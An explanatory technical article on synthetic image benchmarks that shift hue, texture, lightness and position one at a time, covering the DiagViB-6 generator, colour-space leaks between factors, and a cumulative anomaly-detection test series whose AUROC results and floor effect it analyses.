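# Synthetic benchmarks with graded covariate shifts: changing hue, texture, lightness and position to test the robustness of learned models

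## What a covariate shift is and why one would build it artificially

A covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model receives in use differ from those it was trained on, but the correct answer for each input stays the same. For example, developers might train a classifier to read handwritten digits on images where every digit is red and sits at the top left, then test it on images where every digit is blue and sits at the bottom right. The digits are no harder for a person to read. If the classifier now reads a 7 as a 1, it has only partly learned the shape of a 7 and has also learned something about red pixels in one corner.

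*Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (2021) describes a real experiment on the position part of this case. A network learned letters that each appeared in only one area of the canvas, although together they covered all of it. It recognised a letter only in the area where that letter had appeared in training. When it later learned digits at a single spot, it was no better at recognising them elsewhere.

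Suppose the digit classifier scores 98% on the red images and 60% on the blue ones. Colour or position could have caused the drop, and a single test cannot separate them. A further test set could keep the digits at the top left and change only their colour to blue. If the score already falls there, colour alone is enough to lower it. A synthetic benchmark with graded covariate shifts does this systematically. A program generates the images, and its user changes one known property after another to find where in the series the model starts to fail.

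### Covariate shift and its neighbours

Training examples, each an input X (here an image) with a label Y, come from a joint distribution P(X, Y). The 2009 collection *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, uses "dataset shift" for any case where this distribution differs between training and test. The joint distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) P(X), where P(X) describes how often each input occurs and P(Y|X) how likely each label is given the input. Under a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. ("Covariates" is the statistical term for input features.) A standard example, used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

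A covariate shift can hurt a model because training constrains it only where the training inputs lie. A model that has the true P(Y|X) loses nothing under such a shift, according to Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' summary of the book's opening chapter, by Amos Storkey. But when test inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution (roughly, the region where training inputs can occur), that distribution leaves P(Y|X) undetermined there, as Chen and Xia (2026) state formally in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Blue digits never occurred in training, so nobody could check from the training data that P(Y|X) stayed the same for them. It holds because whoever painted the 7 blue stipulates that it is still a 7. That stipulation is reasonable for digits, but it would not be for a model that judges whether fruit is ripe, because colour indicates ripeness.

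The textbook correction for covariate shift fails when the training set lacks a kind of input that appears at test time. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) derives this correction, which weights each training example by β = p(x)/q(x), where p is the density of that input at test time and q is its density in training. If blue digits made up 10% of the training set and make up 50% of the test set, each blue training image counts five times. If the training set had no blue digits, q would be zero for them and the weight would have to be infinite.

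Other shifts can lower a score just as much, and they break different assumptions:

- **Label shift** changes P(Y) and keeps P(X|Y). A disease becomes more common, but the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- **Concept shift** changes P(Y|X), the meaning of the label itself. *Dive into Deep Learning* uses the names of soft drinks, which differ from one part of the United States to another.
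- **A changed correlation** leaves the label's meaning alone but alters what usually accompanies it. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass and fail on cows elsewhere. In the notation of *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), with Z for the incidental attribute (the grass), P(Y|Z) changes while the label's relation to the rest of the input stays put.

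The last of these is the easiest to confuse with the opening case. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two. If every 3 in training is red and every 8 is blue, a test set that mixes these colours freely contains new pairings of digit and colour but no new colours. In the opening case, colour was unrelated to the label during training, and the test set contains a colour that was absent from the training data.

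Published definitions of covariate shift contradict one another, as Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) found in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, and one of them even allows P(Y|X) to change. Their own definition admits covariate shift only where the input causes the label, as when a card user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. With handwritten digits, the label causes the input, because the writer intends a 7 and then draws it. Strictly, then, painting the digits blue is a concept shift in their scheme, since it changes P(X|Y) and leaves P(Y) fixed. However, *Dive into Deep Learning* notes that if the input fully determines the label, P(Y|X) stays fixed whichever way the causation runs. A legible 7 meets this condition, so recolouring it can still count as covariate shift. People who build benchmarks mostly use a looser definition. *Control+Shift*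 (Friedman and Chowers, 2024), for example, distinguishes only between changes in the observed data and changes in the labelling process.

### Setting the style by hand

A factor of variation is a property of an image or scene, such as hue or position, that a generator can set separately. Wiles and colleagues treat an image as generated from a list of such factors, one of which is the label. They describe a shift as a new distribution over the factors, while the process that turns factors into pixels stays the same. The main case below uses *DiagViB-6* (2021), an image generator with which users can combine six visual factors independently.

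*Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines covariate shift causally. It splits each input into two parts, X = (X_a, X_e). X_a is the content, the features that determine the label, such as the shape of a digit. X_e is the style, features such as colour that the environment influences but that have no bearing on the label. A variable E represents the environment. A covariate shift is an intervention on X_e, written do(X_e = x), and a domain shift is an intervention on E, written do(E = e).

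The "do" refers to the images that result when someone sets the style, which can differ from the images that happen to have that style. If careful writers prefer blue pens, digits found in blue will be neater than average, but painting digits blue does not make them neater. Setting X_e directly removes the influence of whatever normally determines it.

Setting the environment E leaves those mechanisms in place. Carvalho and colleagues use tissue images from five hospitals, which differ in slide staining, image acquisition and patient population. Switching hospitals changes all of these together, so the researchers call domain shifts stronger and harder to withstand than covariate shifts. This is plausible for typical cases but doesn't follow from their definitions. They count a model's internal representation Z as robust to covariate shifts if Z has the same distribution under do(X_e = x)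 and do(X_e = x′) for every pair of styles, and robust to domain shifts if the same holds for every pair of environments. When nothing links style to content, an environment is only a mixture of styles, so a representation that is robust to covariate shifts is also robust to domain shifts. A generator can also set a hue more extreme than any hospital would produce.

In this literature, an environment is a set of data produced under one fixed setting of the factors. *Spawrious* (2023) describes the data from each environment causally, as samples from a different interventional distribution. The reference environment, e0, matches the training conditions, and the tester derives every shifted environment from it. In the opening case, e0 would be the red digits at the top left. Carvalho and colleagues then create environments e1 to e4, changing one more factor at each step.

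### Shortcuts, anomaly detection and AUROC

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not once conditions change. In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the shapes appeared in the other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules fit the training images: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same source can't show which rule the network learned. Pixel counting fails on a test set that randomises size, and the location rule fails on one that moves the shapes. Separating such rules is the main reason to build shifts artificially.

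Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network, then the usual kind for images, would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut. The letter experiments in *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* suggest that this claim is too strong.

Shortcuts are a particular hazard in anomaly detection, the task that Carvalho and colleagues study. An anomaly detector trains only on normal examples and then scores how unusual each new input is. If the normal class is the digit 7 and all the training 7s are red, a red 1 differs from the training data in shape and a blue 7 differs in colour. The detector should flag the 1 and pass the 7, but the training set contains no information about which difference matters. Carvalho and colleagues give a similar example from banking. A detector trained mostly on transactions made in business hours may come to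 rely on the time of day, and so miss a fraud at noon and flag honest customers who bank at night.

The usual measure for such detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal example, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Say three normal images get scores of 1, 3 and 6, and two anomalies get 5 and 9. That makes six pairs of one anomaly and one normal image. The anomaly scoring 9 beats all three normals, and the one scoring 5 beats two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

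AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked, so it can make a detector look more robust to a shift than it is. Suppose painting the digits blue adds 5 to every score. The normal images now score 6, 8 and 11 and the anomalies 10 and 14, and the AUROC is still 5/6. But if the alarm is set to ring above 7, the detector gave no false alarms before the change and now gives two on the three normal images.

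### Control against realism

Instead of using a generator, one can collect test sets from the world. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) does this with ten datasets in which the shift comes from sources such as new hospitals, new wildlife cameras and new regions. Users of a model will meet these shifts, but several things change at once in each. When a tumour detector does worse at a new hospital, the stain, the scanner and the patients have all changed, and the score cannot show which of them mattered. Koh and colleagues also chose datasets where the shift causes a substantial drop in performance, and they list others where it caused no appreciable drop, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often natural shifts do harm.

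Koh and colleagues grant that the well-defined, isolated shifts in generated test sets allow clean analysis, but warn that robustness to them may not carry over to real deployments. A rendered world can also differ from the real one in ways its makers overlooked. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data for a roadside detector. The detector worked very well on other rendered images but failed badly in a real car, because it had learned the simple texture that the engine used for every roadside.

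Friedman and Chowers describe existing datasets as offering either a known amount of change or realistic images, and try to provide both. They use a generative model that turns random vectors into realistic small photographs. In one setup, a classifier is trained on images from one half of the vector space and tested on images from another half, rotated from the first by a known angle. Accuracy falls steadily as the angle grows, even where a person would hardly notice a difference. But the angle doesn't correspond to a named factor such as hue or position, so a drop in accuracy can be linked to how much the images changed but hardly at all to what changed in them. Linking it to a specific factor still requires a generator with named factors, and anyone using one has three things to decide first.

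The factors changed must be style for the task, meaning that they don't affect the correct label. In digit recognition, position is such a factor because a 6 is still a 6 anywhere on the canvas. Turning the 6 upside down makes it a 9, so that change is not a covariate shift.

*An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared single and combined shifts across 168 pairs of training and test sets, with over 100,000 trained models. Combined shifts usually hurt performance more than single ones, but when one shift was much harder than the others, the others added little. Most combinations mixed different kinds of shift, such as a misleading correlation in one attribute and an unseen value in another, so the result is only suggestive for a series of test sets that introduces an unseen hue and then an unseen position.

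Changing red to orange is a smaller shift than changing red to blue, and a benchmark needs a way to measure that difference. Friedman and Chowers define the intensity of a shift as the share of the test distribution's support that lies outside the training support. If the training set contains a single shade of red, this measure cannot distinguish orange from blue, because both lie wholly outside the training support. For such cases they use the average distance between each test image and its nearest neighbour in the training set, which can be smaller for orange than for blue.

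## How an image generator sets hue, texture, lightness and position separately

Elias Eulig and colleagues at the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence built *DiagViB-6*, the generator that Carvalho and colleagues later used for their series. It makes pictures of a single handwritten digit on a grey background, each described by six factors: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. In a photograph, hue and texture are already combined in the same pixels. The generator sets each factor separately and then combines them, so a user can change one and keep the other five.

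### From a handwritten digit to a finished picture

The program composes each picture in five steps:

1. It takes a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale scans, and applies a threshold, so that each pixel either belongs to the digit or doesn't. The result is a mask, which works like a stencil.
2. It draws one hue and two lightness values. The hue combines with each lightness value to give a colour, for example a dark green and a light green.
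3. It cuts a crop from a grey-scale texture image and uses the crop's pixel values as mixing weights. Where the weight is w, the digit gets the colour (1 − w) × dark + w × light. With a brick texture, pale mortar would come out light green and the bricks a darker green.
4. It enlarges or shrinks the coloured digit.
5. It places the digit at the chosen position on a background of 128 by 128 pixels.

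Lightness is a pair of numbers because of the third step. With only one lightness value, the two colours would be identical and the texture would disappear.

Each factor has a fixed number of classes, and each class covers a region of possible values. The supplement to *DiagViB-6* gives these regions:

| Factor | Classes | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 9 | vertical and horizontal coordinate each in 1/7–2/7, 3/7–4/7 or 5/7–6/7 |
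| Hue | 6 | arcs 30° wide, centred on 0° (red), 60° (yellow), 120° (green), 180° (cyan), 240° (blue) and 300° (magenta) |
| Lightness (two values) | 4 | dark: 0–1/11 and 4/11–5/11; darker: 2/11–3/11 and 6/11–7/11; brighter: 4/11–5/11 and 8/11–9/11; bright: 6/11–7/11 and 10/11–1 |
| Scale | 5 | small 0.69–0.74, smaller 0.80–0.87, normal 0.95–1.05, larger 1.15–1.25, large 1.35–1.45 |
| Shape | 10 | the MNIST digits 0 to 9 |
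| Texture | 5 | crops of tiles, wood, carpet, bricks or lava |

Despite its name, "darker" is lighter than "dark". The classes give 9 × 6 × 4 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 54,000 combinations. The main paper has a shorter table with rounded boundaries, such as 0.1–0.3 where the supplement has 1/7–2/7, so the supplement is the better source for rebuilding the generator.

The regions have gaps between them. If red ended at 30° and yellow began there, two oranges at 29° and 31° would look the same but have different labels. The gaps also guarantee a minimum size for every change. Going from red to yellow shifts the hue by at least 30°, and going to the next scale class changes the digit's size by at least 8%. Changes can still be much larger than the minimum. For example, a red at 345° and a yellow at 75° are 90° apart.

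Gaps cause problems for some models. Eulig and colleagues also trained β-VAEs, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them, with a training penalty that pushes those numbers towards a bell-shaped distribution. The rebuilt images were poor when the penalty was strong. The researchers suspected that this was because the widely spaced positions fit a bell curve badly. The images improved markedly when they fixed every digit at the centre.

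The program draws a new value from within the region for each image. An environment with "green" digits therefore contains many greens, as well as many different handwritten 7s. *DiagViB-6* contrasts this with earlier datasets that had only a single tone of red or a single cylinder. If a network were trained on only one exact red, any other red would be new to it, and a test with blue digits would partly measure its response to unfamiliar pixel values in general.

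Some evidence suggests that such variety also matters in training. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors* (2022), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, used generated pictures to teach networks the basic factors before testing them on other image sets. Networks trained on pictures of MNIST digits were less accurate than those trained on silhouettes of everyday objects. The researchers attributed this to the digits varying less within a class, since one handwritten 1 looks much like another.

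### One pixel in two hues

Consider one pixel of a green digit in the "dark" class. The hue is 120°, the two lightness values are 0.05 and 0.40, and the texture weight at this pixel is 0.25. Assume that the program specifies colours in HSL (hue, saturation S and lightness L), with S at its maximum of 1.

The conversion to red, green and blue (RGB) values, as given in *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), needs two quantities:

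C = (1 − |2L − 1|) × S and m = L − C/2

At a hue of 120°, the green channel gets C + m and the other two get m. For L = 0.05 this gives C = 0.1 and m = 0, so the darker colour is (0, 0.1, 0). For L = 0.40 it gives C = 0.8 and m = 0, so the lighter colour is (0, 0.8, 0). The texture weight mixes them:

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275

The pixel is (0, 0.275, 0). Changing only the hue, to 240°, moves the 0.275 from the green channel to the blue channel, so the pixel becomes (0, 0, 0.275). Its HSL lightness stays at 0.1375.

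To a viewer, however, the digit has become much darker. Relative luminance measures how bright a colour is to the human eye. For standard displays, it is calculated by undoing the curve used to encode brightness, then adding the red, green and blue values with weights of 0.2126, 0.7152 and 0.0722. The green and blue pixels have the same value in their one active channel, so those values remain equal after the curve is undone. The blue pixel therefore has 0.0722/0.7152, or about a tenth, of the green pixel's luminance.

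Colours with the same HSL lightness can differ in luminance, which is easy to overlook. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* describes its test colours, all at full saturation and L = 0.5, as equiluminant, but their relative luminance ranges from 0.07 for blue to 0.93 for yellow. HSV, which replaces lightness with "value", has the same problem. Programming Design Systems' *Perceptually uniform color spaces* points out that blue and yellow both have 100% brightness in HSV, although blue looks much darker.

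The *DiagViB-6* paper states neither the colour space nor the saturation. The 2022 follow-up lists the colour factor as "Hue value in HSV space", but hue is the same angle in HSL and HSV, so this does not show how the program used the lightness number. If the program passed that number to HSV as the value, the green pixel would be (0, 0.1375, 0), half the figure above. Anyone who needs exact colours should therefore take the colour space and the saturation from the public code. The ratio of one tenth holds in both spaces at full saturation and rises towards one as saturation falls.

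A builder can also set the wrong hue by mistaking the units. *Feature salience* (2026), an experiment with altered photographs, notes that the OpenCV image library stores hue on a scale from 0 to 180, with each unit equal to two degrees. A builder who enters 120 expecting green therefore gets blue.

A network receives three channels of numbers and has no built-in luminance weights, so a color change can be large for a viewer and small for a network, or the reverse. Changing green to blue keeps the sum of the three channels at 0.275 but reduces luminance to a tenth. Changing green to cyan, (0, 0.275, 0.275), doubles the sum but raises luminance by only 10%. Each swap therefore changes more than hue for the viewer or the network.

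Older work on β-VAEs shows that the encoding of colour can matter a lot to a network. *SCAN* (2017) aimed to train a β-VAE to represent the colours of a floor, a wall and an object separately, using images from a simulated 3D room. This was hard with RGB images, because the channels rise and fall in turn as the hue moves smoothly around the colour circle. Converting the images to HSV gave good results.

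One remedy is to choose colours in a space that follows human perception more closely, such as HSLuv. According to HSLuv's own comparison, HSL has only relative lightness and poor hue uniformity, while HSLuv has absolute lightness and good hue uniformity. A green and a blue with equal HSLuv lightness should look about equally bright. But displays can't show every hue equally vividly at a given lightness, so HSLuv stretches its saturation scale to fit, and full saturation is more colourful for some hues than for others. A related space, HPLuv, avoids the stretching but leaves out strongly saturated colours. The benchmark builder therefore has to decide which property to hold constant and accept some variation in another.

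*DiagViB-6* describes its six factors as independent, and a user of the generator can combine any hue with any lightness. The factors are still not independent for a viewer or a network, because changing the hue can also change how bright the pixels are. If a classifier trained on green digits fails on blue ones, the cause may be the new hue or the darker pixels.

### Leaks through texture, scale and position

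Changing a digit's texture, for example from dark wood to pale tiles, can also change its average lightness, because the mixing step combines the two factors. The average HSL lightness of a digit is L₁ + w̄(L₂ − L₁), where L₁ and L₂ are the two lightness values and w̄ is the average texture weight over the digit. In every lightness class, the midpoints of the two regions are 4/11 apart, and adjacent classes are 2/11 apart. So if one texture crop has an average weight of 0.25 and another has 0.75, swapping them changes average lightness by half of 4/11, which is a full lightness class.

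To prevent this, Eulig and colleagues normalised the histogram of each texture image, so that different textures have a similar mix of dark and bright pixels. That removes most of the problem but perhaps not all of it, because the program then crops the normalised image, and one crop of a brick wall may contain more mortar than another. The mask also shows only part of the crop, and a thin 1 shows less of it than an 8. Anyone building such a benchmark should therefore measure average lightness over the visible pixels of the finished digits.

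The pairs of lightness values keep the texture's contrast similar across the four classes. The two values in a pair differ by between 3/11 and 5/11, so bricks should stand out about as clearly, in HSL lightness, on a dark digit as on a bright one. The pairs also keep the hue visible. An HSL colour is black at a lightness of 0 and white at 1, whatever its hue, and the "dark" and "bright" classes reach these extremes. But one value in every pair lies between 4/11 and 7/11, so at full saturation part of the digit stays strongly coloured.

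**Scale affects texture.** *DiagViB-6* resizes the digit after colouring it, so the texture is resized too. Bricks on the largest digits are about 2.1 times as wide as those on the smallest, and shrinking blurs fine detail. A generator could instead resize the mask first and then fill it. The texture would then stay the same size, but a larger digit would show more of it. In either design, a network that responds to texture may react to a change of scale.

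**The effect of a hue change depends on the object's scale.** In *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology*, Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) calculated the Euclidean distance between an image's pixel values before and after a change of hue or scale. They used single objects on a black background and sampled hue and scale independently. A change of hue alters every pixel of the object by the same amount, so the distance is proportional to the square root of the number of pixels. That number grows with the square of the object's scale s, so the distance grows in proportion to s. A small change of scale alters only a thin band of pixels along the outline. The number of pixels in that band grows in proportion to s, so the distance grows in proportion to √s. In their rendered images, the measured exponent for changes of scale was about 0.56, close to the theoretical 0.5.

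The ratio of the two effects therefore depends on the object's size, and no fixed choice of units for hue and scale can remove that dependence. The argument about hue also holds on a grey background, because changing the hue of the object does not change the background. The same change of hue changes the image of the largest digit in the *DiagViB-6* scale range about 2.1 times as much as that of the smallest. If a classifier handles small blue digits but fails on large ones, this difference could be the reason.

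Gupta and colleagues chose colours along the HSV hue circle at full saturation and value. The length of the RGB vector varies around this circle, from 1 at pure red, green and blue to √2 at yellow, cyan and magenta, so equal steps in degrees are not quite equal changes of colour alone.

Changing a digit's position can also change its visible shape, because part of a digit placed too near the edge falls outside the picture. If the *DiagViB-6* coordinates give the digit's centre as a fraction of the picture's height and width, the smallest coordinate, 1/7, puts the centre 18 pixels from the edge, and any digit wider than about 36 pixels is cut off. An MNIST digit is about 20 pixels across, or 29 at the largest scale, so it fits. But the *DiagViB-6* instructions include a step that first makes the digits slightly bigger, "for better texture application", and enlarging them by more than about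 a quarter would make the largest ones too wide to fit.

Gupta and colleagues computed the largest offset at which an object at maximum scale still fits wholly inside their generator's frame, and allowed no position beyond it. The limit must be based on the maximum scale because, with a limit based on normal-sized objects, the frame would cut off the largest objects only at the outer positions, and a fall in accuracy there would look like sensitivity to position.

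This clean separation works for flat pictures, where the generator multiplies a mask by a colour. Gupta and colleagues note that shading, lighting and coloured floors and walls prevent it in the older 3D Shapes dataset.

### Checks on a generator before using it

Each image's label must stay readable, because covariate shift requires the correct answer to stay the same when the image changes. A threshold that breaks thin strokes, or a crop that removes the loop of a 9, can violate this without anyone noticing. People can check this first by labeling a random sample from each environment, especially the extreme ones. If they misread the digits, a drop in the model's score there is not evidence against the model.

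A builder should also confirm that each factor can be recovered from the finished pictures. Eulig and colleagues did this by training networks to name the class of one factor while all the others varied freely, so that no other factor gave the answer away. (Their main studies tie two factors together during training.) They picked three classes of each factor at random, which gives 3⁶ = 729 combinations, generated 43,740 training images, and repeated this for five random picks. Guessing would score 33%. The supplement to *DiagViB-6* reports these average accuracies, in per cent:

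| Model | Position | Hue | Lightness | Scale | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 62 |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 99 | 100 | 77 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| DenseNet | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 70 |
| AlexNet | 100 | 100 | 98 | 97 | 99 | 68 |
| ResNet-50, pre-trained | 99 | 99 | 94 | 74 | 83 | 54 |
| Automatic Shortcut Removal | 100 | 77 | 82 | 92 | 91 | 45 |
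| VAE | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 93 | 34 |
| Factor-VAE | 100 | 97 | 93 | 84 | 91 | 34 |

ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, scored at least 99% on every factor except texture, where it scored 62% with a standard error of 6 points. Wide ResNet-50 reached 86% on the same task, so the pictures must contain the texture information, and much of the shortfall comes from the smaller network. The two VAEs did no better than chance on texture, and their reconstructed images had lost the fine detail.

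The pre-trained ResNet-50 had learned its features from photographs, and the researchers trained only its final layer on the digits. It classified the texture scale correctly 74% of the time, against 99% for the same architecture trained from scratch. Recoverability depends on the model as well as the generator, so anyone testing a pre-trained model should run the check on that model's own features. If a model can barely recover texture, a steady score when texture changes is weak evidence of robustness, because the change may have been too faint for the model to detect. A coarser texture might still lower the score.

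These figures are limited evidence about the generator. The 100% on shape comes from choices among three digits, so it is weak evidence that a 4 and a 9 stay distinct when all ten digits are used. A high score also can't show whether one factor carries information about another, since a network could reach 100% on hue partly by using the fact that blue digits are dark. A sharper test would give the network only the luminance of each pixel and have it predict the hue. If the two were separate, it could only guess, but with the HSL colours above it would probably do better than chance.

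To check that the other factors stay constant, the builder renders a picture twice with the same digit, crop, lightness values, scale and position, changing only the hue. The two images should be identical outside the digit, and inside it the builder can compare average luminance, contrast and the number of visible pixels. This check is most needed for generators that alter photographs with diffusion models, because their construction does not keep the other factors constant.

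It can help to match the whole distribution of lightness and not only its average, because a uniformly grey image and one that is half black and half white can have the same average. In its lightness experiment, *Feature salience* adjusted photographs of animals and vehicles so that the lightness of every image followed the same symmetric curve, centred on 0.5. It then made darker and lighter versions using curves with averages of one third and two thirds. The experiment used HSL lightness, though, so a mostly blue photograph would still look darker than a mostly yellow one.

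When a leak can't be removed, an additional environment can show whether it matters. In the pixel example, the builder could keep the digits green but darken them to match the luminance of the blue ones, by reducing (0, 0.275, 0) to about (0, 0.07, 0). If the model also fails on these dark green digits, darkness alone is enough to make it fail. If it reads them correctly but still fails on the blue ones, the loss of luminance can't fully explain the failure.

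## Building test environments that add one change at a time, and what they showed

A generator that sets each factor separately can produce a series of test environments, each keeping the earlier changes and adding one more. Carvalho and colleagues built such a series with *DiagViB-6* to test how anomaly detectors behave as the style of the images moves away from the training data, and whether an extra term in the training objective would help. They presented it at NeurIPS in 2023.

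### The protocol

Someone repeating the experiment would take these steps:

1. Choose what counts as normal. With MNIST, one digit is normal and every other digit is an anomaly. With Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, one class is normal and one other class supplies the anomalies.
2. Generate two training environments that contain only normal images and differ from each other in every factor.
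3. Generate two validation environments with the same factor settings as the training environments, for checking the detector during development.
4. Generate the test environments e0 to e4, each with both normal images and anomalies. In e0 the factors keep their original settings. Then change hue, texture, lightness and position, in that order, keeping each change once it is made.
5. Enlarge every image to 256 by 256 pixels.
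6. Train each detector five times with different random seeds, and compute its AUROC in each test environment.

The table below shows how the changes accumulate, in the order Carvalho and colleagues used. The values are invented, because their paper doesn't list the real ones.

| Environment | Hue | Texture | Lightness | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e0 | red | bricks | dim | top left |
| e1 | yellow | bricks | dim | top left |
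| e2 | yellow | wood | dim | top left |
| e3 | yellow | wood | bright | top left |
| e4 | yellow | wood | bright | top centre |

The written description is inconsistent in two places. The appendix lists six test environments, e0 to e5, but the table of changes, the main text and the results all stop at e4. A sixth environment would presumably have changed scale, the only style factor that the series does not change. The appendix also lists saturation as a factor where the main text lists hue. The table of changes and *DiagViB-6* itself both use hue, so saturation is probably a mistake.

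Carvalho and colleagues deliberately kept the changes small, to imitate subtle shifts that could still be harmful and to keep them minor compared with the difference between a normal image and an anomaly. But readers can't check how small the changes were without the factor values. A hue change that looks minor on the colour circle may also alter luminance considerably, as with the green and blue pixels.

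Because the values are missing, it is also unclear whether e1 tests the detector on a hue it has never seen or on a new combination of a familiar hue and texture, which would test a different ability. Suppose one training environment has red coats with a brick texture and the other has green coats with a wood texture. If the new hue in e1 is green, only its pairing with bricks is new, whereas blue would be a hue the detector has never seen.

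The validation environments use the same settings as the training environments, so tuning a detector on them reveals nothing about the shifts in the test environments. If a team tuned on e4 instead, it could pick detector settings that happened to suit e4, and its score there would no longer predict much about its performance on other unfamiliar images.

Within each shifted environment, the normal images and the anomalies undergo the same changes. If a change raises every score equally, the AUROC doesn't reflect the extra false alarms, as with the blue digits. Carvalho and colleagues expect this failure from a detector that has learned a shortcut, because it may classify every new image as an anomaly when the shortcut feature changes. They report only AUROC for the series, so readers can't tell from the results how often that happened.

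### The detectors

Carvalho and colleagues used this benchmark to test five detectors that earlier researchers had published between 2020 and 2023. All five use ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, and four start from networks pre-trained on other images.

**STFPM** trains a "student" network to reproduce the internal features of a pre-trained "teacher" network with the same structure, using only normal images. At test time, the anomaly score is the distance between the two networks' features, on the assumption that the student will match the teacher poorly on anything it was not trained on.

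**Reverse Distillation** also starts from a pre-trained network. It compresses that network's features, trains a decoder to rebuild them, and uses the error in the rebuilt features as its score.

MeanShift adjusts a pre-trained network so that its representations of normal images cluster together. A new image's score is the average distance from its representation to those of the two nearest normal training images.

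**CSI** trains its network from scratch. It uses heavily altered copies of the normal images, such as rotated ones, as stand-ins for anomalies and learns to distinguish them from the originals.

**Red PANDA** works with distances too, but it also needs labels for the style factors it should ignore. It uses these labels to remove those factors from its representations.

### Scores on Fashion-MNIST

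The results on Fashion-MNIST are the most complete that Carvalho and colleagues published for the series. These are history by now and describe detectors of that period, but they illustrate well how to read a cumulative series. Each cell gives the average AUROC, with the change from the previous environment in brackets:

| Detector | e0 | e1: hue | e2: + texture | e3: + lightness | e4: + position |
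|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.752 | 0.530 (−0.222) | 0.526 (−0.004) | 0.526 (0.000) | 0.516 (−0.010) |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.737 | 0.660 (−0.077) | 0.655 (−0.005) | 0.582 (−0.073) | 0.543 (−0.039) |
| MeanShift | 0.751 | 0.701 (−0.050) | 0.692 (−0.009) | 0.670 (−0.022) | 0.643 (−0.027) |
| CSI | 0.691 | 0.629 (−0.062) | 0.571 (−0.058) | 0.550 (−0.021) | 0.542 (−0.008) |
| Red PANDA | 0.729 | 0.693 (−0.036) | 0.672 (−0.021) | 0.637 (−0.035) | 0.614 (−0.023) |

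Every detector's score falls over the series, and none rises at any step. Carvalho and colleagues call the decline proportionate to the number of shifts. That description fits Red PANDA, which loses between 0.021 and 0.036 at each step, but it fits the others poorly. STFPM loses 0.236 over the whole series, 0.222 of it at the first change. Reverse Distillation loses most at the hue and lightness steps and almost nothing at the texture step. The number of changed factors would therefore poorly predict how much a given detector loses, so it is useful to record the score at every step.

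Some of the differences are too small to interpret. Carvalho and colleagues report a margin with each average, showing how much the five runs varied. For Reverse Distillation, the margin is 0.013 at e1 and 0.014 at e2, so the drop of 0.005 between them could easily be noise, as could MeanShift's drop of 0.009 at texture. It would be more precise to compute the drop within each run and then average the drops. A run that happens to produce a good detector will tend to score well in every environment, and subtracting within the run removes that variation.

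MeanShift's loss at texture may also have been small because its network responded only weakly to the change. The detector starts from a pre-trained ResNet-50, and the pre-trained ResNet-50 that Eulig and colleagues tested on *DiagViB-6* pictures recovered texture poorly. The comparison is loose, because MeanShift adjusts its network during training.

Each drop measures the effect of one change on images that already have all the earlier changes. Reverse Distillation's drop of 0.073 at the lightness step is the effect of changing lightness in images whose hue and texture have also changed. Changing lightness alone might produce a different drop.

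### The floor effect

STFPM's scores are nearly flat from e1 onwards, but by then the hue change has already lowered them so far that they can barely fall further. The flat scores therefore don't show that STFPM handles changes of texture, lightness and position well, or better than the other detectors in the table.

STFPM scores 0.252 above the chance level of 0.5 at e0, but only 0.030 above it at e1. Even if a texture change would lower its score by 0.1 in otherwise familiar images, that drop could not appear once the score is this close to chance. Statisticians call this a floor effect. STFPM's flat scores from e1 onward therefore don't show whether changes in texture, lightness or position affect it. To measure its response to texture, a tester would have to change texture while keeping the hue familiar.

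An AUROC of 0.5 is not a strict minimum, since a detector can score lower if it ranks anomalies below normal images more often than not. But a detector that has only lost the relevant information ranks images at random, and changing the images further won't make its ranking more random.

STFPM may have fallen so far at the first step because its student learned to imitate the teacher only on normal images in the training styles. On images in a new hue, the student may imitate the teacher badly in general, so that errors due to colour outweigh the smaller errors due to the garment. Carvalho and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would also have to account for why Reverse Distillation, which relies on a similar idea, lost only a third as much.

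A milder version of the problem affects detectors that are still above the floor. The lightness and position changes each remove a little under half of Reverse Distillation's remaining margin above chance, although the raw drops of 0.073 and 0.039 make lightness look about twice as harmful. The margin was 0.155 before the lightness change and 0.082 before the position change. CSI's raw drop is slightly smaller at texture than at hue, but texture takes 45% of its remaining margin and hue takes 32%. The share of the remaining margin isn't necessarily the right scale. Still, if switching to it from raw drops reverses the order of two changes, the data don't support ranking them.

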